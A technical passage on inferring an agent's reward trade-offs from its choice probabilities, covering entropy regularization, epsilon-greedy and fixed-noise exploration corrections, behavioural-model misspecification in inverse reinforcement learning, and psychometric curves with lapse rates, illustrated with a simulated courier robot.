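The bonus weakens the reference policy's influence, so subtracting the full reference log-odds overcorrects. With $\beta = \tau$ and reference odds of 4:1, equal rewards produce odds of 2:1. An observed 80/20 split, which would mean equal rewards without the bonus, now means the ring road's reward is higher by $1.39\beta$.

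A reference penalty also treats future choice differently from an entropy bonus, even when the reference policy is uniform. Within a single state the two have the same effect, because the penalty differs from the bonus only by a constant, $\beta\ln n$ for $n$ options. But that constant is larger in states with more options. For a state with ten equal options, the soft value becomes

$$\beta\ln\Big(\sum_a \tfrac{1}{10}\,e^{x/\beta}\Big) = x,$$

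so the extra options are worth nothing. At the depot exits, a courier with an entropy bonus goes towards the ten lanes at 10:1, while a courier with a penalty towards a uniform reference policy splits evenly. Both have a softmax policy, and both would show an even split in any final choice between equally good routes.

### Variance in continuous actions

When the courier sets a speed instead of choosing a route, its randomness appears as a spread around a typical value. The policy update in Haarnoja and colleagues aims for a density proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, the continuous version of softmax. Near the best action $a^*$, a smooth value function is approximately

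$$Q(a) \approx Q(a^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(a - a^*)^2,$$

where $k$ is the curvature, meaning how sharply the value falls away on either side. The density is then proportional to $e^{-k(a-a^*)^2/2\tau}$. That is a Gaussian, with

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\tau}{k}.$$

Soft actor-critic usually restricts the policy to a Gaussian, and for a Gaussian the formula is exact if $k$ is the curvature averaged over the policy's own choices. Increasing the variance $v$ by a small $\delta$ raises the entropy by $\delta/2v$, and so the entropy bonus by $\tau\delta/2v$, but lowers the expected value by $k\delta/2$. The policy stops widening when the gain equals the loss, at $v = \tau/k$. With several controls, the covariance matrix is the temperature times the inverse of the matrix of curvatures.

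Suppose a delivery covers 10 kilometres. At a speed of $v$ kilometres per hour, it takes $600/v$ minutes and uses $0.01875v^2$ battery units. At the courier's price of 2, the best speed is 20, and the curvature there is 0.225. The standard deviation of the speed is about 2.1 kilometres per hour at temperature 1 and 0.21 at temperature 0.01.

The typical speed is enough to work out the price, though neither figure is. At 20 kilometres per hour, going slightly faster saves 1.5 minutes and uses 0.75 more battery units for each extra kilometre per hour, so the price is 1.5 divided by 0.75, or 2 minutes per battery unit. The temperature barely changes this estimate. At temperature 1, the average speed is about 0.2 kilometres per hour too high, because driving too slowly is worse than driving too fast, and the estimated price is 1.94.

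The spread can change even when the prices and temperature stay the same. For a 20-kilometre delivery on the same kind of road, every cost and the curvature double. The best speed is still 20, but the standard deviation falls from 2.1 to 1.5. The courier looks more decisive on long trips only because the same deviation from the best speed adds twice as much cost. If the engineers trained it on long trips alone with an automatic entropy target, the temperature would also double and the spread would return to 2.1.

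The spread of the actions differs from the spread the network outputs, because Haarnoja and colleagues draw from a Gaussian and pass the result through $\tanh$ to keep actions between −1 and 1. Near an action $a$, this multiplies a small standard deviation by about $1 - a^2$. A network output of 0.25 therefore means a spread of about 0.25 in the middle of the range but only about 0.09 at $a = 0.8$. They also evaluated soft actor-critic by taking the mean action, so logs from a robot deployed in the same way would show no spread.

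The formula also assumes that the value function has a single peak. If the courier robot can pass a bollard equally well on the left or the right, the value function has two peaks with a collision between them. If the robot sampled from a Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks, it would often hit the bollard, so training usually settles on one side, such as the left. The robot then passes on that side every time, with a small variance, although both sides have the same value.

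## Correcting for epsilon-greedy exploration and fixed added noise

A softmax policy's randomness depends on the values of the actions, so an analyst can infer the values from the probabilities. Many agents get some or all of their randomness from a rule that ignores the size of the value gaps, such as an epsilon-greedy draw or fixed-size noise added to a robot's controls. The analyst has to remove this randomness before taking log-odds. If the agent has no other source of randomness, the remainder shows which action is best but not by how much.

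### What epsilon-greedy choices reveal

In the earlier examples, the courier's two routes differ by one minute at one junction (a gap of 1) and by one battery unit at the other (a gap of 2). An epsilon-greedy courier with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes the better route 95% of the time at both. Both log-odds are therefore 2.94, and their ratio implies that a battery unit is worth 1 minute. The ratio would still be 1 if a battery unit were worth 0.1 or 50 minutes, because epsilon-greedy uses the values only to find the best action.

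Knowing the best action gives an inequality on the robot's values. At the two junctions, it shows only that the robot avoids both delay and battery use. On a busy day, the hill saves 1 minute but uses 2 extra units of battery, so a robot that favours the ring road must treat using one unit as worse than half a minute of delay.

### Softmax choice mixed with uniform exploration

Some agents combine the two rules. They follow a softmax policy most of the time and draw uniformly from all $K$ actions for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. An action with softmax probability $p$ then has an overall probability of

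$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The table applies this to the two junctions with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The last column is the ratio of the log-odds with no correction.

| Temperature | Minute junction, softmax alone | Minute junction, mixed | Battery junction, softmax alone | Battery junction, mixed | Price read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.98 |
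| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 0.982 | 0.934 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.9997 | 0.950 | 1.11 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When the gaps are small compared with the temperature, uniform exploration shrinks both log-odds by nearly the same factor, $1-\varepsilon$, so it acts like a slightly higher temperature and almost cancels out of the price. When the gaps are large, both probabilities approach the same ceiling of 95% and the price moves towards 1. Comparisons near an even split are therefore the safest to use when $\varepsilon$ is uncertain, and an exactly even split stays even at any $\varepsilon$.

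Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the same formula for human judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They asked contractors to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated agent, then fitted a reward function to the answers with a softmax model, assuming a 10% chance that the person responded uniformly at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme.

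Assuming that a fixed share of choices is uniformly random limits how far one mistake can move the reward estimate. Under a pure softmax model, a wrong answer at a gap of 10 has a negative log-probability of about 10, and fitting the model will distort the reward to reduce it. With the uniform share, the negative log-probability can't exceed $\ln 20$, or about 3.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues don't explain why they chose a 10% uniform share, and estimates the share from the data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, flips the answer with a constant probability. With two options, a flip rate of $\delta$ turns $p$ into $(1-2\delta)p + \delta$, so a 5% flip rate has the same effect as a 10% uniform share. An analyst who enters the flip rate as $\varepsilon$ removes only half of the floor.

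### Subtracting the floor

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{p' - \varepsilon/K}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The denominator cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so the corrected log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p'_a - \varepsilon/K}{p'_b - \varepsilon/K}.$$

The analyst subtracts the floor from each probability and then takes the log-odds. At temperature 1, the floor is 0.05. Subtracting it changes the minute junction's probabilities from 0.708 and 0.292 to 0.658 and 0.242, which gives log-odds of 1. The same correction gives log-odds of 2 at the battery junction, so the battery-to-minute ratio is again 2.

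If the analyst knows only that $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 0.2, the same observations give prices from 1.90 to 2.22. Allowing $\varepsilon$ up to 0.3 extends the range to 3.33. $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.31, because the floor can't exceed the smallest observed probability, which is 0.157 here. The price grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches that limit. Two probabilities aren't enough to determine the price, the temperature and $\varepsilon$, so the analyst needs either the exploration setting from the training records or a separate estimate of the floor from very one-sided offers.

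The correction also magnifies sampling error. With $n$ independent choices between two actions, the standard error of the corrected log-odds is about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p'(1-p')}{n}}.$$

| Value gap at temperature 1 | Standard error, 100 choices, no exploration | Standard error, 100 choices, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 10 |

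At a gap of 6, nearly all the hill trips come from exploration. More than half of 100-trip logs would contain five or fewer hill trips, and subtracting the floor would leave an estimated probability of zero or less. Such a log gives only a lower bound on the gap.

For a pure epsilon-greedy robot, subtracting the exploration floor always leaves a 100/0 split and infinite log-odds. This correctly recovers the robot's deterministic choice, but that choice doesn't show how strongly the robot prefers the option. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic experts for this reason. Its method relies on entropy regularization to make the reward identifiable.

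An $\varepsilon$ estimated from choices can also absorb errors in the analyst's model of values. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares several models of how people carry experience with an airline from one route to the next. Moving from the best-fitting model towards the ideal learner worsened the fit, and the model needed more decision noise to resemble the participants. A high estimated noise rate may therefore mean that the agent explores a lot, or that the analyst has the wrong values. The paper's main conclusion still held under softmax choice rules, which is a check worth copying.

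### The pattern with three or more actions

With only two actions, a single 95/5 split fits both epsilon-greedy and softmax choice. With three or more, epsilon-greedy gives every inferior action the same probability, while softmax gives better ones more. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) used epsilon-greedy for its simplicity but calls the uniform draw a limitation, because exploration is as likely to pick the worst action as any other.

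The table adds a canal path and a tunnel to the courier's busy-day options.

| Route | Minutes | Battery units | Value | Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | Softmax mixed with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 10 | 3 | −16 | 92.5% | 70.4% | 65.9% |
| Canal path | 13 | 2 | −17 | 2.5% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Hill | 9 | 5 | −19 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
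| Tunnel | 11 | 5.5 | −22 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

Two inferior actions can also have equal probabilities under softmax if their values are equal. The comparison should therefore include a pair whose order doesn't depend on how the robot weighs time against battery use. The tunnel is slower than the hill and uses more battery, so it is worse for any robot that values saving both. If the tunnel and the hill are equally probable while the ring road is much more likely than either, a softmax policy is a poor explanation.

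If the robot follows softmax, few trips are needed to reject pure epsilon-greedy choice, because the canal path is much more common than the other inferior routes. Showing that a robot is epsilon-greedy takes more data. A thousand trips by such a robot would include about 25 on each inferior route, give or take 5, so modest differences between these routes could easily go undetected.

The mixed policy is the hardest to recognise. Its choice probabilities vary with value among the better routes, as in a softmax policy, but are nearly equal among the worst. The hill and the tunnel differ by 3 points, but their uncorrected log-odds are only 0.76. It would take about 370 trips for the difference between them to reach two standard errors.

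### Ties

On a clear day the hill's value rises to −16, the same as the ring road's. If the epsilon-greedy robot breaks ties at random on each trip, it takes each of these two routes 47.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5%. The even split is evidence of indifference, because any gap in value would have produced 92.5% and 2.5%. If the code instead breaks ties by taking the first route in its list, and the ring road is listed before the hill, the hill gets only 2.5%, the same as the tunnel, even though it is tied for best.

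Agents that learn their values rarely have exact ties. A robot might estimate the two routes at −15.98 and −16.03, and would then take the first on every non-exploratory trip. But the estimates keep changing during training, so the higher-valued route may alternate between checkpoints. An analyst who sees 92.5% for the ring road at one checkpoint and 92.5% for the hill at the next can infer that the gap between the two values is probably smaller than the error in the learned estimates.

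*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests handling an unknown tie-breaking method by accepting only conclusions that hold under every method the agent might use. The courier's 92.5% on the ring road then supports the conclusion that the hill is no better, but not that it is worse.

### Exploration that changes during training

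Engineers usually lower $\varepsilon$ during training, as in the schedules described earlier. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), softmax exploration stops by itself after some time. At a fixed temperature, however, it stops only if the gaps between action values become large compared with the temperature.

If the robot's softmax probabilities stay constant while $\varepsilon$ falls, we can correct a pooled log using the average $\varepsilon$, because the mixing formula is linear in $\varepsilon$. This average must be taken over the trips through that junction, not over training time.

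The average $\varepsilon$ differs between junctions if the robot visited them at different stages. If the minute junction's trips come from a period with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the battery junction's from one with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the uncorrected estimate of the exchange rate between battery and minutes is 3.89 for the mixed policy at temperature 1. With the two periods swapped, it is 0.85. For a pure epsilon-greedy robot, the estimates are 3.33 and 0.30, and they depend only on the schedule. Subtracting each junction's own floor corrects the estimates for the mixed policy but can't correct those for the pure one.

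Exploration can also change what the agent learns to prefer. Suppose an alley takes 8 minutes and uses as much battery as the ring road, but has one junction where a wrong turn adds 60 minutes. DQN values a route as if the robot will choose the best action from then on, so it prefers the alley. Other methods, such as SARSA, learn the value of the policy with its exploration included. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two turns to choose from, the robot takes the wrong one 5% of the time. This adds 3 minutes to the alley's average time, making it 11 minutes, and the robot favours the ring road. An analyst who lists the alley at 8 minutes will see the robot reject a faster route that uses no more battery, which no positive weights on time and battery use can explain.

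### Fixed Gaussian noise in continuous control

Some continuous-control methods, such as TD3, learn a deterministic policy and add Gaussian noise with a fixed spread to its actions during training. This noise is the continuous counterpart of epsilon-greedy exploration, because engineers choose its spread and the value function doesn't affect it.

When engineers add a fixed amount of noise, the previous section's formula, in which variance equals temperature divided by curvature, gives a meaningless answer. Suppose they add noise with a standard deviation of 2 kilometres per hour to the courier's speed. An analyst who assumes an entropy-regularized policy at temperature 1 will infer a curvature of 0.25 for every trip. The true curvature is 0.225 for a 10-kilometre delivery, which is close to the inferred value only by coincidence, and 0.45 for a 20-kilometre one.

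Comparing states where mistakes have different consequences shows which kind of noise is present. If a single entropy-regularized policy handles both trip lengths, the variance on long trips is half that on short trips, whereas fixed noise produces the same variance on both. About 35 trips of each length are enough for a twofold difference in variance to reach two standard errors.

We can still infer the price from the centre of the distribution. For the 10-kilometre delivery, a robot whose best speed is $v$ must have a price of $16{,}000/v^3$, which is 2 at 20 kilometres per hour. With noise of 2 kilometres per hour, the average speed over a hundred trips has a standard error of 0.2, and the estimated price has a standard error of 0.06.

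The centre depends slightly on how training used the noise. If the algorithm finds the best noiseless action and adds noise only to explore, the centre is exactly 20. If it instead trains a Gaussian policy of fixed width on its own noisy actions, the centre moves to about 20.2 and the estimated price is 1.94, the same values as under entropy regularization at temperature 1.

Limits on the action can cause a larger error. If the courier's software caps its speed at 21, about 31% of trips will run at exactly 21 and the average will fall to 19.6, which gives an inferred price of 2.12. The median stays at 20, so it is the better estimate of the centre whenever many actions are at a limit.

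### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless

All these corrections require the analyst to know which rule produced the choices. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong rule. In their framework, the agent follows one rule, and the analyst, who has unlimited data, finds a reward that would produce the same policy under another. They then check whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the agent's true reward and, by a stronger standard, whether the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

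They apply this to three behavioural models:

- Under *optimality*, the agent takes only optimal actions.
- Under *Boltzmann rationality*, it follows a softmax policy over action values that assume optimal choices later.
- Under *maximal causal entropy*, it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in the previous section.

For the Boltzmann model, they prove that an analyst who assumes the wrong temperature will still rank all policies correctly. No other error in the behavioural rule has that guarantee. The same result holds for the causal entropy model when the analyst assumes the wrong weight for its entropy bonus. The temperature may depend on the reward function, but it must be the same in every state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the robot with different temperatures at its two junctions, which fits the wrong price of 4 inferred from its behaviour.

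This is because a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, and the scaling factor cancels out of the price as before. In later work, Skalse and Abate show why models of this kind must be sensitive to the reward's scale. Suppose a rule gives the same policy when the reward is multiplied by any positive factor. As that factor approaches zero, every reward function approaches zero everywhere. If the rule is continuous, every reward function must then produce the same policy, so behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward. Epsilon-greedy choice ignores scale and avoids this result only because it is discontinuous, with probabilities that jump at a tie.

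The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error under the weaker standard. It recovers the correct optimal policies from any rule that gives every action a positive probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely. Entropy-regularized agents can break this condition, as the courier did when it preferred longer routes because they offered more lanes. The optimality model tolerates no error. If applied to a robot with a probability floor, it would treat every route as optimal.

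### What follows for epsilon-greedy data

An epsilon-greedy agent gives every action a probability of at least $\varepsilon/K$ and gives the best action the highest probability. If it ranks actions by their optimal values and splits ties evenly, it meets the condition above. It then follows from the theorems above that an analyst who mistakes it for a softmax agent will still infer a reward with the correct optimal policies, provided that the fitted model reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. The same applies to softmax mixed with uniform exploration.

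The first exception is an agent that learns values under its own exploration, which may rank the alley below the ring road even though the alley's optimal value is higher. The second is an agent that always takes the first of two tied routes, which makes the other look strictly worse. In the second case the inferred best route is still optimal, so the error is harmless to someone who wants to copy the agent but serious for someone looking for indifference.

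The inferred reward can still rank other policies wrongly. Fitting a softmax model at temperature 1 to the four-route epsilon-greedy robot puts the ring road 3.61 points above each of the other routes. A policy that always takes the canal path has a true average of −17, which is better than the −19 of a policy that picks the ring road or the tunnel with equal probability. Under the inferred reward, the canal path is 3.61 points below the ring road and the mixed policy is only 1.81 below it, so the order is reversed.

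The guarantee also does not extend to the trade-off between time and battery. With two routes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the analyst can explain the choices at both junctions with a penalty of 2.94 per minute and 2.94 per battery unit. These penalties also reproduce the busy-day 95/5 split exactly. But if the hill takes 7 minutes, saving 3 minutes for 2 extra units, the fitted model predicts that the robot will take the hill 95% of the time, when it actually takes the ring road 95% of the time. No single pair of penalties fits all four comparisons, so the theorem's requirement of an exact fit is not met. The analyst should take this as a sign that the softmax assumption is wrong.

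*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) interprets Skalse and Abate as showing that an incorrect behavioural model almost always produces an incorrect reward. This is too strong in general. A wrong temperature doesn't affect the ranking, and many other errors preserve the optimal policies. The theorems establish when a guarantee exists, but the inferred reward may still be good enough in a particular case without one.

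### Wrong discount factors and dynamics

Analysing multi-step behaviour also requires assumptions about how much the agent discounts future reward and how its actions change the state (the dynamics). Skalse and Abate measure the error that wrong assumptions cause in the inferred reward. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means that they rank policies in opposite orders. For all three models, they prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. An error in the dynamics has the same consequence.

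Their explanation for the discount factor uses an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose the agent is a courier with a discount factor of 0.94, and the stop is a hub. If we add $0.94x$ points for reaching the hub and subtract $x$ points for leaving it, the two changes cancel after discounting, so the courier behaves as before whatever $x$ is. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can't tell the original and modified rewards apart from behaviour, but would calculate values for stopping at the hub that differ by $0.01x$. With $x = 500$, the difference is 5 points, enough to reverse the choice.

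The example for dynamics is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 point for each of these moves, and another might take away 1 point for a straight move and give 2 for a diagonal one. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 point under both, so the agent behaves identically. If the analyst believes the grid isn't slippery, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it.

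Both examples rely on rewards that contain large or oddly arranged terms which cancel in the true environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and that restricting the possible rewards may remove such cases if the true reward is among those that remain. An analyst who knows that only minutes and battery units matter to the courier faces a more ordinary error. If the battery penalty arrives 20 steps after the choice and the true discount factor is 0.95, assuming 0.94 changes the inferred weight of a battery unit relative to a minute from 2 to 2.47. If the penalty arrives immediately, the assumed discount factor doesn't affect this weight.

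They also prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee an accurate reward after a small disturbance to the observed policy. The simplest example is a reward close to zero. Reversing its sign reverses the ranking of policies but barely changes the agent's behaviour. Setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't help, since most of a large reward can be terms that don't affect behaviour.

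Heavy exploration creates the same difficulty in practice. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and a temperature of 1, the courier takes the better route at the minute junction only 52.3% of the time. An analyst who observed a hundred trips would infer the wrong route about three times in ten, as at temperature 10, even if they knew $\varepsilon$ exactly.

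## Testing for indifference by varying the trade-off in steps

One pair of choice probabilities can't determine the courier's price, temperature and $\varepsilon$ together, so the exploration correction needed a figure from the training records. An analyst who controls the terms can estimate all three from behaviour by offering the same trade-off at a series of prices and plotting how often the courier accepts.

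Suppose one route saves $x$ minutes, another saves one battery unit, and the two are otherwise the same. The courier values one battery unit at 2 minutes, so the value gap in favour of the faster route is $x - 2$. The table gives the probability that the robot takes the faster route. The epsilon-greedy robot breaks exact ties at random. The last column shows the results for the mixture of softmax and uniform exploration from the previous section.

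| Minutes saved, $x$ | Value gap | Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Softmax mixed with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

### Reading the choice curve

For a price $p$, the mixture's choice curve is

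$$P(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-p)/\tau}}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives a pure softmax policy, and letting $\tau$ approach zero gives an epsilon-greedy one. When $x$ equals $p$, the probability is one half for any $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$, so the midpoint of the curve estimates $p$. The curve levels off at $\varepsilon/2$ on the left and $1 - \varepsilon/2$ on the right, which gives the exploration rate. After the analyst subtracts the floor of $\varepsilon/2$, the log-odds rise by $1/\tau$ for each extra minute, so the slope gives the temperature in minutes. A robot that chooses uniformly at random has a flat curve at 50%, so it has no midpoint.

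With 200 draws at each offer from 0 to 4 minutes, the estimated indifference point of a pure softmax courier at temperature 1 has a standard error of about 0.08 minutes. An epsilon-greedy courier's indifference point is much easier to find because its choice probabilities jump there. The analyst can start with the range from 0 to 4, offer the middle value, see which route the robot usually takes, and discard half of the range. Ten draws per offer are almost always enough to tell whether the robot takes a route 95% or 5% of the time, so nine rounds, or 90 draws, narrow the indifference point to within a hundredth of a minute. Epsilon-greedy choices at one fixed offer show only which route the robot values more, but varying the offer puts a tight bound on the difference. The estimate still includes any error in the robot's learned values.

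Neuroscientists use the same procedure with animals. According to *Logistic analysis of choice data* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2022), logistic regression, which fits a softmax curve to choices, came from economics and has become an important tool in neuroscience. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), mice choose between different quantities of two juices. The paper defines the juices' relative value as the amount of the less preferred juice at which the animal is indifferent between that amount and one unit of the other, and treats the steepness of the curve as an inverse temperature.

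That work fits the curve to the logarithm of the quantity ratio, which doesn't suit the courier, whose values are linear in minutes. Suppose the log-odds are −1 at an offer of 1 minute and 2 at an offer of 4 minutes. A straight line in $x$ crosses zero at 2, the correct indifference point, while one in $\ln x$ crosses at 1.59. The choice of scale matters less when there are offers close to the indifference point on both sides.

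The offers also have to be ones the robot's training prepared it for. If no delivery in training saved 10 minutes, the right-hand end of the curve shows how the network extrapolates.

### Why the offers must include extreme ones

Over the range from 0 to 4, the mixture is almost indistinguishable from a pure softmax policy at a slightly higher temperature. At $\tau = 1.17$, pure softmax matches the mixture's probabilities at all five offers to within 0.7 percentage points, so an analyst would need thousands of draws at each offer to detect the difference.

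At $x = 10$, where the gap is 8, a softmax courier at temperature 1 takes the worse route about once in 3,000 trips, so 200 trips will probably include no such choice. A courier following the mixture takes it on 5% of trips, or about 10 in 200.

The next table gives approximate standard errors when the analyst estimates the price, temperature and floor together, with 200 draws from the mixture at each offer. The true slope is 1 and the true floor is 0.05.

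| Offers | Standard error of the price | Standard error of the slope, $1/\tau$ | Standard error of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.015 |

The extreme offer barely affects the estimate of the price, but without it the data contain almost no information about the floor and very little about the temperature.

The result from one extreme offer is still ambiguous, because a softmax robot with a temperature of 2.7 would also take the worse route 5% of the time at a gap of 8. At $x = 20$, that robot would take it only about 0.1% of the time, whereas a floor would keep the rate at 5%. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021) applies the same standard to animals. It counts only errors that persist however easy the task becomes, since an error on the easiest trial tested might only mean that the trial wasn't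 easy enough.

### When the robot leans towards one route

Suppose the robot is biased 4:1 towards the faster route, so it takes that route 80% of the time when the two are equally valuable. The bias adds $\ln 4$, or 1.39, to the log-odds at every offer. At temperature 1, this shifts the whole curve left, moving its midpoint from 2 to 0.61. The curve keeps its shape, so it is identical to that of an unbiased robot that values the two routes equally at an offer of 0.61.

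At other temperatures the midpoint moves by $\tau\ln 4$. If a purely epsilon-greedy robot habitually breaks ties in favour of the faster route, this habit changes only the choice at exactly 2 minutes, and the step stays where it was.

If the lean comes from a known reference policy, the analyst can subtract it as before. If it comes from the order or labels of the options, the analyst can remove it by offering both arrangements and averaging the log-odds. The mouse experiments handle a preference for one side similarly, by fitting two curves with the same steepness and different midpoints.

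A lean towards the faster route itself is harder to remove, because it goes wherever the time saving goes. The analyst can expose it by varying the battery side of the trade-off as well. With $k$ battery units against $x$ minutes, the midpoint is

$$x = 2k - \tau\ln 4.$$

At temperature 1, the midpoints for one, two and three battery units are 0.61, 2.61 and 4.61. They rise by 2 per unit, which is the value the robot places on each unit. Extending the line back to zero units gives −1.39, which is the lean. A robot that valued each unit at 0.61 and had no lean would have midpoints of 0.61, 1.23 and 1.84. This method assumes that every battery unit is worth the same, so a robot that guards its last units of charge more carefully would need a different model.

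How the analyst presents the offers can also change the estimate. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* (2022) compares two monkeys' choices in two tasks, one of which presented the offers in sequence. In the sequential task, both animals had shallower curves, favoured the second offer and had higher relative values. A relative value measured in one format is therefore weak evidence about behaviour in another, and an analyst studying a language model should measure relative values in the format where the answer matters.

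### Fitting a curve with a floor

Psychologists have dealt with floors for decades, because people in perception experiments sometimes blink or press the wrong button. They call these errors *lapses* and fit what they call a psychometric function,

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x),$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\gamma$ is the lower limit and $1 - \lambda$ the upper one. The courier's curve is the special case in which $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both equal $\varepsilon/2$, a form that *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism* (2021) also uses.

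The term "lapse rate" has two meanings, which differ by a factor of two. Some researchers use it for $\lambda$, the distance between the curve's upper limit and 100%. *Psychophysical measurements in children* (2017) uses it for the share of trials on which the participant isn't attending, which corresponds to $\varepsilon$. If that share is 5%, the upper limit is 97.5%, because half of the guesses are correct.

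Leaving out the lapse rate can badly distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill (2001) illustrate this with an imaginary observer who completes six blocks of trials and makes no errors in the easiest block until its 50th and last trial. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, that one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. As with the mistaken human judgments in the previous section, a model without a floor on the probability of error has to change its fit to accommodate one very unlikely error, here by flattening the whole curve. When the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the error.

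For the courier, the size of the error depends on the offers. The next table shows the estimates an analyst gets by fitting a pure softmax curve to the mixture, with the same very large number of draws at each offer. The true price is 2 and the true temperature is 1.

| Offers | Price read | Temperature read |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 2.07 | 1.57 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1.37 | 2.16 |

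When offers are spaced evenly around the true indifference point, the errors on the two sides cancel, so the estimate of that point stays accurate. But the analyst doesn't know the indifference point in advance, and if all the offers fall on one side of it, the estimate is off by nearly a third. An extreme offer makes the exploration floor measurable, but it worsens the estimate if the analyst then fits a curve without a floor.

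Collecting more data doesn't correct the bias caused by fixing the lapse rate at zero. In the simulations that accompany the example, described in the preprint *The psychometric function I* (2000), Wichmann and Hill found that this underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the bias was about the same with 960 trials as with 120. With more trials, the 95% interval narrowed around the wrong value and often excluded the true one.

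Fixing the rate at a small positive number worked only if the true rate was within about 0.01 of that number. An analyst who has $\varepsilon$ from the configuration file can safely fix the rate at $\varepsilon/2$. An analyst who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ should let the rate vary, over a wider range than 0 to 0.06. That range suits attentive people but would exclude any robot with $\varepsilon$ above 0.12.

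Researchers disagree about how well a free lapse rate works. Wichmann and Hill found the resulting slopes and thresholds essentially unbiased with 480 trials or more. According to the University of Mississippi, a 2012 paper by Nicolaas Prins confirmed that fixing the rate at zero causes bias, but found that considerable bias remained when the rate was freed as Wichmann and Hill recommend. *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, on Prins's website, adds that the problem was worst when an adaptive method chose the offers. Such methods concentrate on the middle of the curve, where the floor has little effect.

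The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, likewise states that freeing the lapse rate does not help if few or no trials come from near the curve's limits. The standard errors for the courier support this. The disagreement is therefore mostly about data collection, and an analyst can avoid most of it by including extreme offers on both sides.

Prins suggests two ways to use fewer draws to estimate the floor. One is to fit several curves together with a single shared lapse rate, which suits a robot that has the same $\varepsilon$ in every state. The other is to use an adaptive method that makes extreme offers only when they would reduce the uncertainty in the midpoint or the slope.

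The lower and upper limits may also lie at different distances from 0 and 1. Suppose that on a fifth of its trips the courier ignores the offer and follows a default script, which takes the battery-saving route nine times in ten. The lower limit is then 0.02 and the upper one 0.82. The observed curve crosses 50% at 2.41 minutes, although the courier's indifference point is still 2 minutes. Fitting separate lower and upper limits corrects this error because it recovers the midpoint of $F$, which is the indifference point.

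### Checking the method on simulated robots

Before using the procedure on a real agent, the analyst should run a *parameter-recovery check*, which tests it on simulated agents with known parameters. The analyst picks an indifference point, temperature and exploration rate, simulates choices at the planned offers with the planned number of draws, and fits the curve, then repeats the simulation and fit many times. If the estimates don't centre on the chosen values, the design or the fitting procedure needs to change.

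Wichmann and Hill simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 336 combinations of lapse rate, sample size, spacing of trials and fitting method. They used the rule of thumb that an estimator's bias should be less than a quarter of its standard deviation. By this standard, some of the designs were poor, as well as some of the fits. For several ways of spacing the trials, 120 trials were too few even when the lapse rate was a free parameter.

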